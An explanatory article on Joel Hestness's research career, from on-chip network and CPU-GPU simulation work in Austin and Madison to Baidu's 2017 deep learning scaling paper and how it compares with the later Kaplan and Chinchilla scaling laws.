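# Joel Hestness's career in computer architecture and deep learning research

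## Who is Joel Hestness, and how did he start in research?

Joel Hestness is a computer scientist who trained as a processor designer and then moved into deep learning. He is best known as first author of a 2017 paper from the Chinese internet company Baidu showing that the error of deep learning models falls predictably as their training data grows. He went on to lead the core machine learning team at Cerebras Systems. The company's main product is the wafer-scale engine, which it describes as the largest chip ever made.

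Hestness's web page, which dates from his time at Baidu, covers the first part of this outline but leaves out several dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| No date given | Bachelor's degrees in computer science and mathematics, University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| By late 2007 | Doctoral research at the University of Texas at Austin, under Stephen Keckler |
| 2011 or 2012 (inferred) | Transfer back to Madison, after four and a half years in Austin |
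| December 2016 | PhD from Wisconsin–Madison, with Keckler and David Wood as advisors |
| After the PhD, until at least September 2018 | Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab (no exact start or end date given) |
| By May 2024 | Cerebras (no joining date given) |

Hestness's four and a half years in Austin probably ended between the spring of 2011 and the spring of 2012. In the acknowledgments to his dissertation, *Synchronization and Coordination in Heterogeneous Processors* (2016), he wrote that he had started research with Keckler more than nine years earlier, and Norman (2011), writing for the University of Texas, still described him as a graduate student there in April 2011. O'Reilly (2018) listed him as a Baidu speaker at a September conference, and the podcast episode *Powering AI with the World's Largest Computer Chip with Joel Hestness* (2024) introduced him as a principal research scientist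 at Cerebras. A biography from TWIML, the podcast's publisher, also lists AMD Research and NVIDIA Research, without dates. In 2008 he cofounded 3 Day Startup, a nonprofit that teaches entrepreneurship and that by his count has reached more than 10,000 students.

### Chips and neural networks

A CPU (central processing unit) is a general-purpose processor with a modest number of cores, each of which works quickly through its own instructions. A GPU (graphics processing unit) performs thousands of similar calculations at once. According to *Exploiting Parallelism in GPUs* (2014), a Duke University thesis, a GPU can be orders of magnitude faster than a CPU and use less energy on work that splits easily into independent pieces.

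Either kind of processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Main memory is slow and sits outside the chip, so designers add caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip that hold copies of data in current use. In the 64-core chip that Hestness and his colleagues modeled in Austin, a core could read its own nearest cache (the L1) in 3 cycles, or ticks of the chip's clock. Reading a larger cache that all the cores shared (the L2) took 8 cycles, and reading main memory took 150. These figures exclude the time that requests and data spend crossing the on-chip network, the wires and routers that link the cores, the caches and the controllers that connect to main memory.

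Manufacturing every candidate design would cost too much, so computer architects test their ideas in an architecture simulator, a program that imitates a processor in detail. The most faithful kind, a full-system simulator, runs a whole operating system and real applications. One run can take weeks or months.

Hestness's later work is on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training a network means repeatedly showing it examples, measuring the error in its predictions, called the loss, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training a large network also means moving enormous quantities of numbers between memory and processors, which is roughly the problem Hestness had studied as a graduate student.

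### Shorter routes across a crowded chip

His first project in Austin was about trends in hardware reliability. He says Doug Burger's course on historical readings in computer architecture settled his interest in the field. The earliest paper he lists, from 2009, is about wiring.

Chips at that time had dozens of cores, and architects expected hundreds. The usual on-chip network was a mesh, a grid in which each router connects only to its immediate neighbors. A message between opposite corners of an 8-by-8 mesh takes 14 hops from one router to the next, and each hop adds delay and uses energy.

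Grot, Hestness and colleagues, in *Express Cube Topologies for On-Chip Interconnects* (2009), worked from a standard expression for the time that a message needs on an empty network:

T = (r + w) × H + L / W

Here r is the delay at each router, w the delay on the wire between two routers, H the number of hops, L the length of the message in bits and W the width of the channel in bits per cycle. Adding direct connections between distant routers reduces H. But a chip has room for only so many wires, and splitting them among more channels makes each channel narrower, which increases L / W.

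An existing design, the flattened butterfly, had this problem. It connects every router directly to every other router in its row and column, so no message needs more than two hops, but the number of channels grows with the square of the number of routers in a row. With 64 terminals (cores or other units attached to the network), each channel in the comparison was 144 bits wide, and a 576-bit message took 4 cycles to pass through it. With 256 terminals, the width fell to 72 bits and the same message took 8 cycles.

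Grot and colleagues proposed Multidrop Express Channels, or MECS. Each router sends on one channel per direction. That channel passes all the other routers on that side of the row or column, and any of them can take the message off. A small circuit near each stop checks the address and keeps the message from traveling further than it has to, which saves power. A message still needs at most two hops, one along the row and one along the column. The channels are 288 bits wide at both network sizes, so the 576-bit message always takes 2 cycles to send.

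In simulations of lightly loaded networks with artificial traffic, MECS delivered messages about 9% faster than the flattened butterfly at 64 terminals and 14 to 20% faster at 256. With traffic from PARSEC, a standard collection of parallel programs, the advantage at 64 terminals was nearly 10%. Under heavy load, MECS did less well on one pattern, in which every node in a row sends to the same column and the messages pile up at the router where they turn. The team estimated that it also used about 18% more energy per message than the flattened butterfly, though far less than a mesh in which four terminals share each router. The PARSEC programs put little load on the network, so for them the shorter delay probably mattered more than the lost capacity.

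### Netrace: replaying traffic in the right order

To get the PARSEC results, the team recorded the memory traffic of a simulated 64-core chip and replayed it in a separate program that simulated only the network. This avoided simulating the entire chip again for each network design. Hestness's first paper as lead author, published in December 2010, addresses a flaw in this method.

An ordinary recording, or trace, lists each message with the cycle in which it entered the network. Replay sends the messages at those same cycles. But the original times depended on the speed of the original network, because many messages cannot exist until another has arrived. Take three messages:

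- A: a core requests data from the shared cache.
- B: the cache sends the data back.
- C: the core, now able to continue, requests something else.

Suppose that every trip took 10 cycles during the recording, and that an architect wants to test a network on which every trip takes 30. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore the time that the core and the cache need for their own work.)

| Message | Original recording | Ordinary replay, slower network | Replay with dependencies, slower network |
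|---|---|---|---|
| A | leaves 0, arrives 10 | leaves 0, arrives 30 | leaves 0, arrives 30 |
| B | leaves 10, arrives 20 | leaves 10, arrives 40 | leaves 30, arrives 60 |
| C | leaves 20, arrives 30 | leaves 20, arrives 50 | leaves 60, arrives 90 |

In the ordinary replay, the cache returns the data 20 cycles before the request for it has arrived. All three messages are on the network together from cycle 20 to cycle 30, although on a real chip only one could be there at a time. Over millions of messages, such overlaps make the simulator show congestion that would not happen. The simulator also misses most of the slowdown, ending the sequence at cycle 50 instead of cycle 90.

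Hestness, Grot and Keckler fixed this in *Netrace* by storing the dependencies in the trace. They defined message j as dependent on message i if i must arrive before j can leave, or if a chain of such links connects the two. They ran a full-system simulation of 64 cores running Linux and PARSEC programs, and recorded every message between the caches and memory. They gave the simulated chip an idealized network with no congestion to keep accidental delays out of the recording. A second program then compared each recorded message with those from the previous million cycles to find which ones had to arrive first. A reply, for example, depends on the earlier request for the same memory address.

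During replay, the network simulator holds each message until every message it depends on has arrived. A slow network therefore delays the messages that follow, as it would on a real chip. The total delay along the longest chain of dependent messages links the network's speed to the program's running time.

The hardest dependencies to find are those inside the program itself, where one instruction needs the result of another. The team avoided most of this problem by modeling simple cores that make memory requests one after another. The 2010 version did not cover the many real processors that reorder instructions. A trace is also valid only for the caches and cores that produced it, so an architect who changes either has to record a new one.

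*Netrace* (2011), a longer technical report by Hestness and Keckler, compared replay with and without dependencies against full-system simulation on three PARSEC programs. Ordinary replay overstated the load on the network by between 11.6% and 54.4%, while the error with dependencies was never more than 5.8%. Netrace's predictions of running time were less consistent. They were within 1.5% for x264, a video encoder, but 10.5% too high for canneal and 20% too low for blackscholes. Hestness and Keckler attributed the two larger errors to differences between the simulations they were comparing. For canneal, Linux had spread the work over 53 cores in one run and 62 in the other. That explanation is plausible, but three programs are a small sample, and a user of the tool could encounter the same kind of mismatch.

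Netrace looks stronger as a way of ranking designs. In Netrace, replacing a mesh with MECS cut canneal's average message delay from 33.4 cycles to 11.9 but made the program only 11% faster. Full-system simulation with matching delays gave the same 11%. Ordinary replay could not have shown this speedup, because its running time is the same on any network. The 2009 comparison of message delays probably still holds despite the criticism, since ignoring dependencies raised average delays by at most about 5% in these tests.

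The gain in speed was smaller than Hestness and his coauthors had first suggested. In December 2010 they wrote that the method could be orders of magnitude faster than full-system simulation. In the technical report, the average speedup was 2.5 times, ranging from 1.4 to 17, and they expected a larger speedup for more complex cores. Another group, Macdonald, Nitta and colleagues, also found that traces without dependencies can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about message delay and running time. Their finding supports including dependencies in traces, though not this particular tool.

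### Kilo-NOC and the question of credit

*Kilo-NOC*, a June 2011 paper by Grot, Hestness and colleagues, is about chips with a thousand connected components. Programs on such a chip share its network and memory controllers, and one program can use so much of them that the others get too little. Quality of service here means guaranteeing each program its allotted share of the network, whatever the others do. Earlier schemes put the hardware for this in every router, which took up a lot of chip area and used a lot of energy.

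Kilo-NOC confines that hardware to the parts of the chip that hold shared resources such as memory controllers. MECS channels carry messages straight into those regions without passing through routers that belong to other programs, and the routers elsewhere can stay simple. The team also changed how routers hand messages on so they need less storage for messages in transit. The team estimated from models that these changes together would reduce the network's area by 45% and its power use by 29% compared with an advanced network that offered quality of service without them. A magazine version, *A Qos-Enabled On-Die Interconnect Fabric For Kilo-Node Chips* (2012), appeared in IEEE Micro's "Top Picks" issue, a yearly selection of notable work in computer architecture.

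Hestness is second of four authors on the 2009 paper, on *Kilo-NOC* and on the magazine article, each time behind Boris Grot, another graduate student in Austin. The main ideas seem to have been Grot's before Hestness joined. In *Scalable On-Chip Interconnect Topologies* (2008), Grot and Keckler had already examined how such networks grow. In *Topology-aware Quality-of-Service Support in Highly Integrated Chip Multiprocessors* (2010), Grot, Keckler and Mutlu had proposed confining quality of service to shared regions. Hestness may have contributed more to the simulations, since he also coauthored a 2009 report on getting PARSEC to run on M5, the simulator the group used. His role in Netrace is clearer, because he is first author of both the paper and the technical report, and he is the contact on the project page where UT Austin offers the tools and traces to other researchers.

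## What did his doctoral work on combined CPU-GPU chips build and find?

In Madison, Hestness joined the Wisconsin Multifacet group. His Austin projects had mostly concerned the wires between cores, but his PhD was about chips whose CPU and GPU cores share one memory and use it in very different ways.

Most computers then kept the GPU on a separate card with its own memory. A program had to copy its data to the card before the GPU could start, then copy the results back. In the system Hestness later simulated, the link to the card carried 8 gigabytes per second (GB/s), while the GPU could read its own memory at up to 179 GB/s. Chip makers had begun to sell heterogeneous processors, which put CPU and GPU cores on one chip with a shared memory and made the copies unnecessary. The more advanced designs also had cache coherence, which prevents a core from using an outdated copy of data that another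 core has changed. Hestness wrote that nobody had yet published programs that used these abilities together, or a simulator that could test them with reasonable accuracy.

### gem5-gpu: joining two simulators

Power, Hestness and colleagues (2014), in *gem5-gpu*, presented such a simulator, which they made from two existing ones.

The first, gem5, is a full-system CPU simulator that succeeded the M5 simulator Hestness had used in Austin. Its memory component, Ruby, simulates caches and the traffic between them, and users can write their own coherence rules. At the time, gem5 had no GPU model. The second, GPGPU-Sim, simulates the cores of NVIDIA's GPUs, but its caches were hard to reconfigure and it could not simulate how long the CPU's work or copying data would take.

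Hestness is the seventh of 16 authors on the 2011 gem5 paper. His position is little indication of how much he contributed, because the sixth to fourteenth authors are listed alphabetically. On his web page, he names the infrastructure for running the PARSEC programs as his contribution.

The team took the GPU cores from GPGPU-Sim and nearly everything else from gem5, and joined the two where the cores send requests to memory. A program runs in the combined simulator like this:

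1. The user takes a program in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, and links it to gem5-gpu's library in place of NVIDIA's.
2. The program starts on a simulated CPU core. When it launches a GPU task, called a kernel, a special instruction passes the request to the simulated GPU. The CPU can continue with other work in the meantime.
3. The GPU cores run the kernel's threads (separate streams of instructions) in groups of 32, called warps.
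4. When the threads of a warp use general memory, a coalescer merges requests for the same block of data. If 32 threads each want a 4-byte number from the same 128-byte block, one access serves all of them.
5. Ruby takes the merged access, finds the data in a cache or in main memory, and works out how long the access takes.

GPGPU-Sim still handles a few special memories, such as the scratchpad, a small store inside each GPU core that the programmer controls directly.

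The coherence rules differ between the CPU and GPU. The CPU caches follow MOESI, a standard scheme with five possible states for each block. A GPU core's L1 cache has only two states, valid and invalid, and may hold outdated data until threads synchronize or a kernel ends, when it discards that data. The GPU's shared L2 cache stays coherent with the CPU caches. Users can also choose a version with separate CPU and GPU memories and explicit copies between them.

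To check the simulator, Power and colleagues configured it to resemble an NVIDIA GTX 580, a GPU on a separate card. Its results on small memory tests closely matched those from the real card. On programs from Rodinia, a benchmark collection for mixed CPU-GPU systems, simulated run times were mostly within 22% of the real ones. The team attributed the main differences to GPGPU-Sim's model of the GPU core. Because a separate card does not share memory with the CPU, this check did not cover the coherent shared memory the simulator was built to model. Comparisons between two simulated designs are probably more reliable than the absolute times.

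Jason Power is first author and Hestness second. Hestness calls himself "a primary contributor" and thanks Power and Marc Orr for discussions about the simulator's design. His contribution is clearest in the features his dissertation describes as necessary for its experiments. These include the queue that coalesces GPU requests and sends them to Ruby, and support for thread synchronization operations.

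Another of these features limited the length of Ruby's queues, which had been unlimited. This did little harm with CPUs alone, but with a GPU on the chip, more than a thousand requests could get ahead of a single CPU request, which might then wait tens of thousands of cycles. On real chips the wait is usually hundreds of cycles, even under heavy load. The unlimited queues sometimes made simulated programs 3 to 8 times slower.

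### How the two kinds of core use memory

In *A Comparative Analysis of Microarchitecture Effects on CPU and GPU Memory System Behavior*, Hestness, Keckler and Wood (2014) used the simulator to compare four CPU cores with four GPU cores. To isolate the effect of memory, they gave every core nearly the same peak speed, about 22.5 billion calculations per second. Each group of cores had 1 MB of L2 cache, and main memory could deliver 32 GB/s. Each CPU core ran one thread, while each GPU core could hold 1,536. They ran CPU and GPU versions of nine Rodinia programs, and improved some versions that were poorly suited to their hardware.

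| Range across the nine programs | CPU versions | GPU versions |
|---|---|---|
| Accesses that found their data in the L1 cache | 95.5–99.7% | 0.5–87.7% |
| Average bandwidth requested from main memory | 0.3–7.0 GB/s | 1.1–23.8 GB/s |
| Highest bandwidth requested over a short interval | 11.7–30.0 GB/s | 35.6–114.9 GB/s |

The GPU's low L1 figures look worse than they are because coalescing and scratchpads remove most repeated requests before they reach the cache. Together they reduced accesses to general memory by a factor of 27 on average, compared with the CPU versions. Where the CPU and GPU versions did the same work for each result, they accessed main memory about equally often.

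A GPU kernel's threads start at nearly the same moment and usually begin by reading their data, so the GPU's requests arrive in bursts that far exceed what memory can deliver, while the CPU's requests are spread more evenly over time.

The team then delayed main memory's responses by 200 to 600 memory cycles. The GPU portions of the programs slowed by at most 5%, because a GPU core can work on other threads while some wait. The CPU versions slowed far more. But the GPU portions were up to 60% more sensitive than the CPU versions to reductions in memory bandwidth.

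On a shared chip, a burst of GPU memory accesses could push the CPU's data out of a common cache, and the delay would hurt the CPU more than the GPU. This difference also complicates the quality-of-service problem from Hestness's Austin years, since equal shares of bandwidth would affect the CPU and GPU differently.

The CPU's disadvantage may be smaller on real hardware. The published specification of the simulated CPU doesn't list a prefetcher, which fetches data before a core requests it. Hestness and colleagues acknowledged that prefetching could eliminate much of the wait for data when a program reads memory in a regular pattern.

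### Why removing the copies was not enough

In *GPU Computing Pipeline Inefficiencies and Optimization Opportunities in Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Processors*, Hestness, Keckler and Wood (2015) studied what existing GPU programs would gain from running on a chip that combines a CPU and a GPU. They surveyed 58 programs from four benchmark collections and simulated 46 of them, first with a separate GPU card and then on a single chip with most of the data copies between CPU and GPU memory removed.

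Run time fell by only 7% on average. Eliminating copies saved 11%, and the CPU portions gained another 6% because more of their data stayed in cache. But the GPU portions became 9% slower on average, because when the GPU accessed memory that the operating system had not yet assigned, the CPU had to handle these requests one at a time. Three programs accounted for most of this slowdown.

The larger problem was that the programs still ran the CPU and GPU in turns, leaving each idle while the other finished a whole stage. The team examined one program, kmeans, in detail. It sorts points into clusters, using the GPU to measure distances and the CPU to adjust the cluster centers.

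| Version of kmeans | Run time compared with the row above | GPU in use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate card, with copies | – | 18% of the time |
| Single chip, no copies | about half | 39% |
| CPU uses results as soon as the GPU produces them (estimate) | 40% shorter | nearly 65% |
| The same, in pieces small enough to stay in cache (simulated) | 32% shorter | 80% |

Rewriting every program this way would have taken too long, so the team estimated the benefit of overlapping the work with a formula:

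R = S + max(C − S, P, G)

R is the new run time, C is CPU time, P is copying time and G is GPU time. S is the part of C that cannot overlap with anything. Suppose a hypothetical program spends 30 milliseconds on the CPU, 5 of which cannot overlap, 25 on copying and 45 on the GPU. If these stages run one after another, the program takes 100 milliseconds. With perfect overlap it takes 5 + 45 = 50, and removing the copies as well changes nothing, because the GPU is still the slowest part. This is why the estimates for separate cards and single chips were close. Hestness and colleagues argued that the real advantage of a shared chip is that programs with overlapping stages are easier to write and can pass data through the caches.

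The team rewrote three programs, and the run times came within 3.1% of the formula's predictions. But all three were easy to divide into independent pieces, and the formula does not cover cases where one stage needs the complete output of another. A second estimate, for moving work to idle cores, was more speculative because it assumed that any work could be divided perfectly between CPU and GPU. In his dissertation, Hestness put the average potential improvement from restructuring programs at 1.7 times, with a maximum of 20, but these figures are best read as upper limits.

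The memory measurements are better supported. About half of main memory accesses occurred because a stage used more data than the caches could hold and had to fetch some of it again.

### The dissertation: cheaper waiting and better handovers

Hestness defended his dissertation, *Synchronization and Coordination in Heterogeneous Processors*, in November 2016. He argued that CPU and GPU cores can work together efficiently on the same data if the hardware reduces how long threads wait for one another and how often data leaves the cache before the next task has used it.

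The first source of slowdown is barriers, points in a program where each thread in a block must wait until all the others have arrived. Hestness measured their effect on a real NVIDIA GTX 860M by removing them from compiled programs and comparing run times, though the altered programs could give wrong answers. Many programs ran more than 20% slower with barriers, with slowdowns of up to 65%. In simulation, about 70% of the lost activity came from uneven work, with early warps waiting for late ones.

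His solution, the Transparent Fuzzy Barrier, lets a warp that reaches a barrier early continue with later instructions if this cannot affect what other threads read or write. Calculations on a thread's own values can run immediately. In the fullest version, a small buffer holds instructions that use shared data until the barrier is complete, while the warp moves on to later instructions that do not depend on them. The buffer needs about 1 kilobyte per GPU core, and programmers do not have to change their code.

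In simulation, this made programs sensitive to barriers 6.1% faster on average and 14% faster at best. An earlier proposal to change the order in which warps run gained 1%. Another, in which the compiler chooses instructions to run during the wait, gained 1.5%.

The second technique, Q-cache, addresses handovers. GPU programs often finish writing a large set of results before the next task starts to read them. In Hestness's simulations, newly written data typically stayed in a 1 MB cache for about 9,000 cycles, while the typical time before a program read it again was at least 80 times as long. Running the writing and reading tasks together shortens the gap, but the writer can still get too far ahead and fill the cache. A programmer can try to prevent this by estimating how much unread data the cache holds:

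data in cache = (tasks added to the queue − tasks finished) × data read and written per task

The last term can change with the program, its input and the chip, so programmers have to guess cautiously. Q-cache instead measures in hardware how fast one task writes and the other reads, and slows down whichever is too far ahead. Programs using it ran 20% faster on average than the best software-only versions.

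Hestness tested both techniques only in simulation, and he had to adapt programs to evaluate Q-cache. The barriers produced a modest gain on a broad set of existing programs. The larger gain from Q-cache depends more on whether future software would resemble the programs he adapted. The publication list on his web page, which runs to August 2017, includes no separate paper on either technique.

### What became of the tools

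Hestness described gem5-gpu in 2016 as one of the most widely used simulators of its kind, but gave no figures. The use of gem5 itself is better documented. Ramadas, Kouchekinia and Sinclair report in *Further Closing the GAP* that about 20% of simulation-based papers at leading computer architecture conferences have used it in recent years.

The same Wisconsin group found serious errors in gem5's public GPU model. Compared with real AMD GPUs, its memory delays were off by 272% on average and its bandwidth by 70%. Corrections reduced these errors to 25% and 16% in the group's preliminary tests. A later abstract, *Narrowing the GAP*, reports that main memory bandwidth was still off by 88% before further changes raised the simulated figure from 153 to 583 GB/s.

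These errors should not count against gem5-gpu, because the public model appears to have a separate origin. AMD Research's *The AMD gem5 APU Simulator* (2015) describes a GPU model that AMD developed as its own extension of gem5. gem5's documentation page *GPU Models* covers that model and its AMD successor but does not mention gem5-gpu. Ramadas and colleagues cite a 2018 AMD paper as the earlier published version. The AMD model and gem5-gpu both rely on Ruby, so they may share some weaknesses. But several of the faults that Ramadas and colleagues identified concern AMD's hardware specifically, such as missing support for instructions that bypass a cache.

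It is unclear whether Hestness contributed to AMD's model, because his time at AMD Research, like his time at NVIDIA Research, is undated. His own web page mentions neither, and both workload papers list his affiliation as Wisconsin. NVIDIA Research lists *A Comparative Analysis of Microarchitecture Effects on CPU and GPU Memory System Behavior* on its website, but that could be solely because Keckler worked at NVIDIA by then.

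## What did he do at Baidu, and what did the 2017 scaling paper show?

After his PhD, Hestness became a systems research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab. He studied how deep learning behaves as it grows and how to spread one training run over a large cluster of machines, according to the speaker biography for his San Francisco talk, Hestness (2018), *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*. The lab built systems that recognize speech, generate speech and process text, and wanted more data and computing power to improve them.

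The other way to improve a product was to invent a better network, but Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* that such advances often depend on "unreliable epiphany". Most researchers already believed that more data helped. The nine authors, all at Baidu, wanted to predict how much it would help in real applications.

### Measuring a learning curve

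A learning curve, in this sense, relates the amount of training data to a model's error on examples it has not seen. The team measured one like this:

1. Take a leading model and a large dataset. Shuffle the data and cut it into shards that roughly double in size: 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. Keep separate validation data for scoring every model.
2. Find the best network for the smallest shard by training many versions with different numbers of layers and units. Leave out techniques such as weight decay, which stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.
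3. Move to the next shard, train a new set of candidates, usually larger, and keep the one with the lowest validation error. In most cases, also search for the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and batch size (how many examples the model sees per step).
4. Plot the lowest error for each shard against the size of the shard, with logarithmic scales on both axes.

The team did this for machine translation, language modeling (predicting the next word or character), image classification and speech recognition. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time. In every case, much of the curve was close to a straight line, which on these axes means a power law:

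ε(m) = αm^β

Here ε is the error, m is the number of training examples, and α is a constant that sets the height of the line. The exponent β is negative and sets the line's slope. The closer β is to zero, the less each increase in data reduces the error.

Hestness and his coauthors divided the full curve into three regions. In the first, a model has too little data to do better than chance. Image models stayed there until they had about 25 pictures of each of the 1,000 kinds of object. Next comes the power-law region. Finally, the curve flattens at an irreducible error, which remains because some examples have wrong labels or are impossible to predict. The team saw this last region only in toy problems but expected it in real applications too.

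### How much does more data help?

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent β | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Wrong word pieces | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Language, by word | Loss | −0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |
| Language, by character | Loss | −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Images | Wrong first guess ("top-1") | −0.309 | 19% | 9.4 times |
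| Speech | Wrong characters | about −0.30 | 19% | 10 times |

The last two columns follow from the exponents and ignore irreducible error. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^β, which for word models is 2^−0.066, or about 0.955. Halving the error requires 2^(1/0.066), or about 36,000, times as much data. This figure is very sensitive to rounding because the exponent is small. With −0.0656, a more precise value the team also gave, it is about 39,000.

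The word-model figure could not have served as a plan, because a factor of 36,000 is far outside the range the team tested. Their largest shard of text was only 400 times the size of the smallest. Halving the loss may also be impossible, because the result would be below an estimated lower limit for English text. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) put the loss of the best word models at 3.37 and chose a target of 2.48, close to that limit.

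The tasks also use different measures of error, which affects the exponents. When the team counted an image as correct if the right answer was among the model's first five guesses, the exponent changed from −0.309 to −0.488. But when they measured images by loss, as they did for words, the exponent was −0.350, still about five times as steep as the one for words. So language does seem to need much more data for the same relative gain.

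The design of the network made little difference to the slope. In word models, two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one piece at a time and carry information forward, had exponents of −0.066 and −0.070. Changing the optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters, lowered the error of character models by about 5% but barely changed the slope. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times the data would halve the error. The team found nothing that made their curves that steep, and no theory that explained the slopes they measured.

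The largest models often did worse than the trend, and the team took this as a sign of poor settings. More tuning brought the word models back to the trend line or just above it, which supports that explanation. But the team tuned hardest where the results disagreed with the power law, which weakens the evidence. The evidence for the translation exponent is weaker still, since it rests partly on extrapolating the curve.

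The best model size also followed a power law, growing more slowly than the data. For most word models the exponent was about 0.69, so with ten times the data, the best network was about five times as large. For images the exponent was 0.573, so the best network was less than four times as large.

### What did this mean for chip designers?

If error and model size both follow known curves, a designer can estimate how much accuracy a faster chip will buy. Suppose that training work is proportional to the number of examples multiplied by the number of parameters. For word models the work then grows as m^1.69. A chip ten times as fast could process 3.9 times the data in the same time, with a suitably larger model, and the loss would fall by about 9%. For images, the same chip could process 4.3 times the data and reduce top-1 error by about 36%. (These figures are an illustration based on the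 paper's exponents.)

The team also suggested that some shortcuts, such as calculating with less precise numbers, might be worthwhile. Lower precision makes a chip faster but can reduce accuracy, by up to 20% in their example, and they thought larger models and more data might easily recover the loss. This is more convincing for images than for language. By their exponents, cancelling a 20% rise in error takes about 1.8 times the data for images but about 16 times for words.

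Hestness had spent his doctorate studying how processors use memory. Memory was also a constraint at Baidu, where the largest models often did not fit on a single GPU. Training was slow too, with the longest runs taking six weeks. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, included the power-law results in his slides for ScaledML, a machine learning conference.

At the SysML conference in 2018, Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, questioned the belief that larger models must take longer to train. They found that larger models needed fewer steps to come within 1% of their lowest validation loss:

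steps ≈ a × D^k₁ / M^k₂ + b

D is the size of the dataset, M is the size of the model, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the model's size roughly halved the number of steps, but each step took about twice as long, so the total time stayed about the same. In one set of small character models, the total time fell. The effect stopped beyond a certain model size. The team used at most 10% of each full dataset. They also kept the same learning rate and batch size for every model size, which may have favored some sizes over others.

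Ardalani and colleagues wanted to shorten the steps with hardware that could divide a single model among several chips. The more common method gives each chip a full copy of the model and a share of the examples, but it stops helping beyond a certain number of chips. They cite the website of Cerebras, where Hestness later worked. In his September 2018 talk, Hestness presented the finding on training time together with the power laws, as tools for predicting the accuracy and cost of a training run.

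*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* used the curves to forecast what higher accuracy would require. Hestness and colleagues presented it in February 2019 at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming. They asked machine learning experts what accuracy each application should reach, drew on earlier estimates of irreducible error, and solved the equations for the data and model size required. To reach those targets, datasets would have to grow by 33 to 971 times, and models by 6.6 to 456 times.

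Word models needed 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters. One pass through that much text would take a single chip about 84 years. The team then worked through how to reduce this to about a week:

- A more economical network design, together with a larger vocabulary, brought the ideal time down to 2,707 days. Allowing for the limits of the chip's cache raised it to more than 4,000.
- With 1,024 chips, each holding a copy of the model, a pass would take 6.2 days. But each copy needed about 126 GB of memory, and a chip had 32.
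- With 2,048 chips, and each copy divided among four of them, the model could fit. A pass would take 7.2 days, with the chips doing only 14.5% of the arithmetic they were capable of.

Hestness and colleagues therefore asked for chips with much more memory and larger caches, though they said new designs were heading in the opposite direction. They also expected models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That forecast held up well, as GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion. The detailed hardware estimates held up less well because they were based on recurrent networks, while GPT-3 was a transformer, which processes all the words of a training passage at once.

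### Was the 2017 paper the first?

Power-law learning curves are much older than the Baidu paper. The Baidu team cited 1992 work by Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues, who derived such curves mathematically. In 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs published *Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence*. They fitted power laws to the errors of neural networks trained on small samples, then used the curves to predict which networks were worth training on a full database. The Baidu team similarly suggested that researchers could compare new designs on small datasets, but did not cite the Bell Labs paper.

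Hestness and his colleagues discussed a 2001 study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who used up to a billion words of text to train programs to choose between easily confused words. The Baidu researchers described the study's method as similar to their own and thought its errors also followed a power law. They estimated from its results that model size grew as m^0.72, close to their own figure for word models.

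Baidu also had an earlier example in its 2016 paper on Deep Speech 2, the lab's speech recognition system. Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a fixed-size model on increasing amounts of speech, and error rates fell roughly as a power law. Gregory Diamos co-wrote both that paper and the 2017 one, so the lab had some evidence of the pattern before Hestness finished his PhD.

Hestness and his coauthors made the narrower claim that they were the first to measure how both error and model size change with data across a broad range of applications and models. None of these earlier studies contradicts that claim, because Banko and Brill studied one language task, the Deep Speech 2 experiment used one model size, and the Bell Labs group was choosing between classifiers. The 2017 paper's main contribution was to show the same pattern in four quite different fields with modern networks, and to measure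 how the slopes differed.

### How did later scaling laws change the question?

The term "scaling law" now usually covers more than a learning curve. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes a framework that relates loss to model size, data and compute (the total calculation used in training). Its central purpose is to divide compute well between model size and data. The Baidu team could estimate the compute needed to reach a given accuracy, but did not work out the best way to divide a fixed amount of it.

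Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI took up that problem in 2020. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) recounts that they fitted curves to hundreds of small experiments and concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models, with data growing slowly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), fewer than two per parameter.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 models, with between 44 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

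L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the irreducible loss. The other letters are fitted constants, and both exponents are positive here because the powers are in the denominators. If the model is so large that A/N^α is close to zero, the formula reduces to a learning curve like Hestness's with the constant E added. Hoffmann's group found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same compute.

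The three groups' results imply very different amounts of data for a model eight times as large:

- Hestness's exponent for word models implies about 20 times the data.
- Kaplan's rule, which 12 Grams of Carbon's *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper* repeats, was about 5 times.
- Hoffmann's rule is 8 times.

Hestness's team looked for the best model for a given amount of data, whereas Hoffmann's looked for the best use of a given amount of compute. Hestness's larger figure therefore does not mean that he had found the Chinchilla rule early or overshot it.

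Kaplan's and Hoffmann's answers conflicted, and later researchers traced most of the difference to method. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) summarize two investigations in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. One group attributed the difference to three things: leaving out the last layer's computation, the length of the warmup (the early phase in which the learning rate rises), and optimizer settings that did not change with model size. Another group pointed to Kaplan's omission of embedding parameters, the values that represent each token, which make up a large share of a small model. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested Hoffmann's result against inconsistencies of up to 15.2% in the reported model sizes and found that the ratio stayed near 20.

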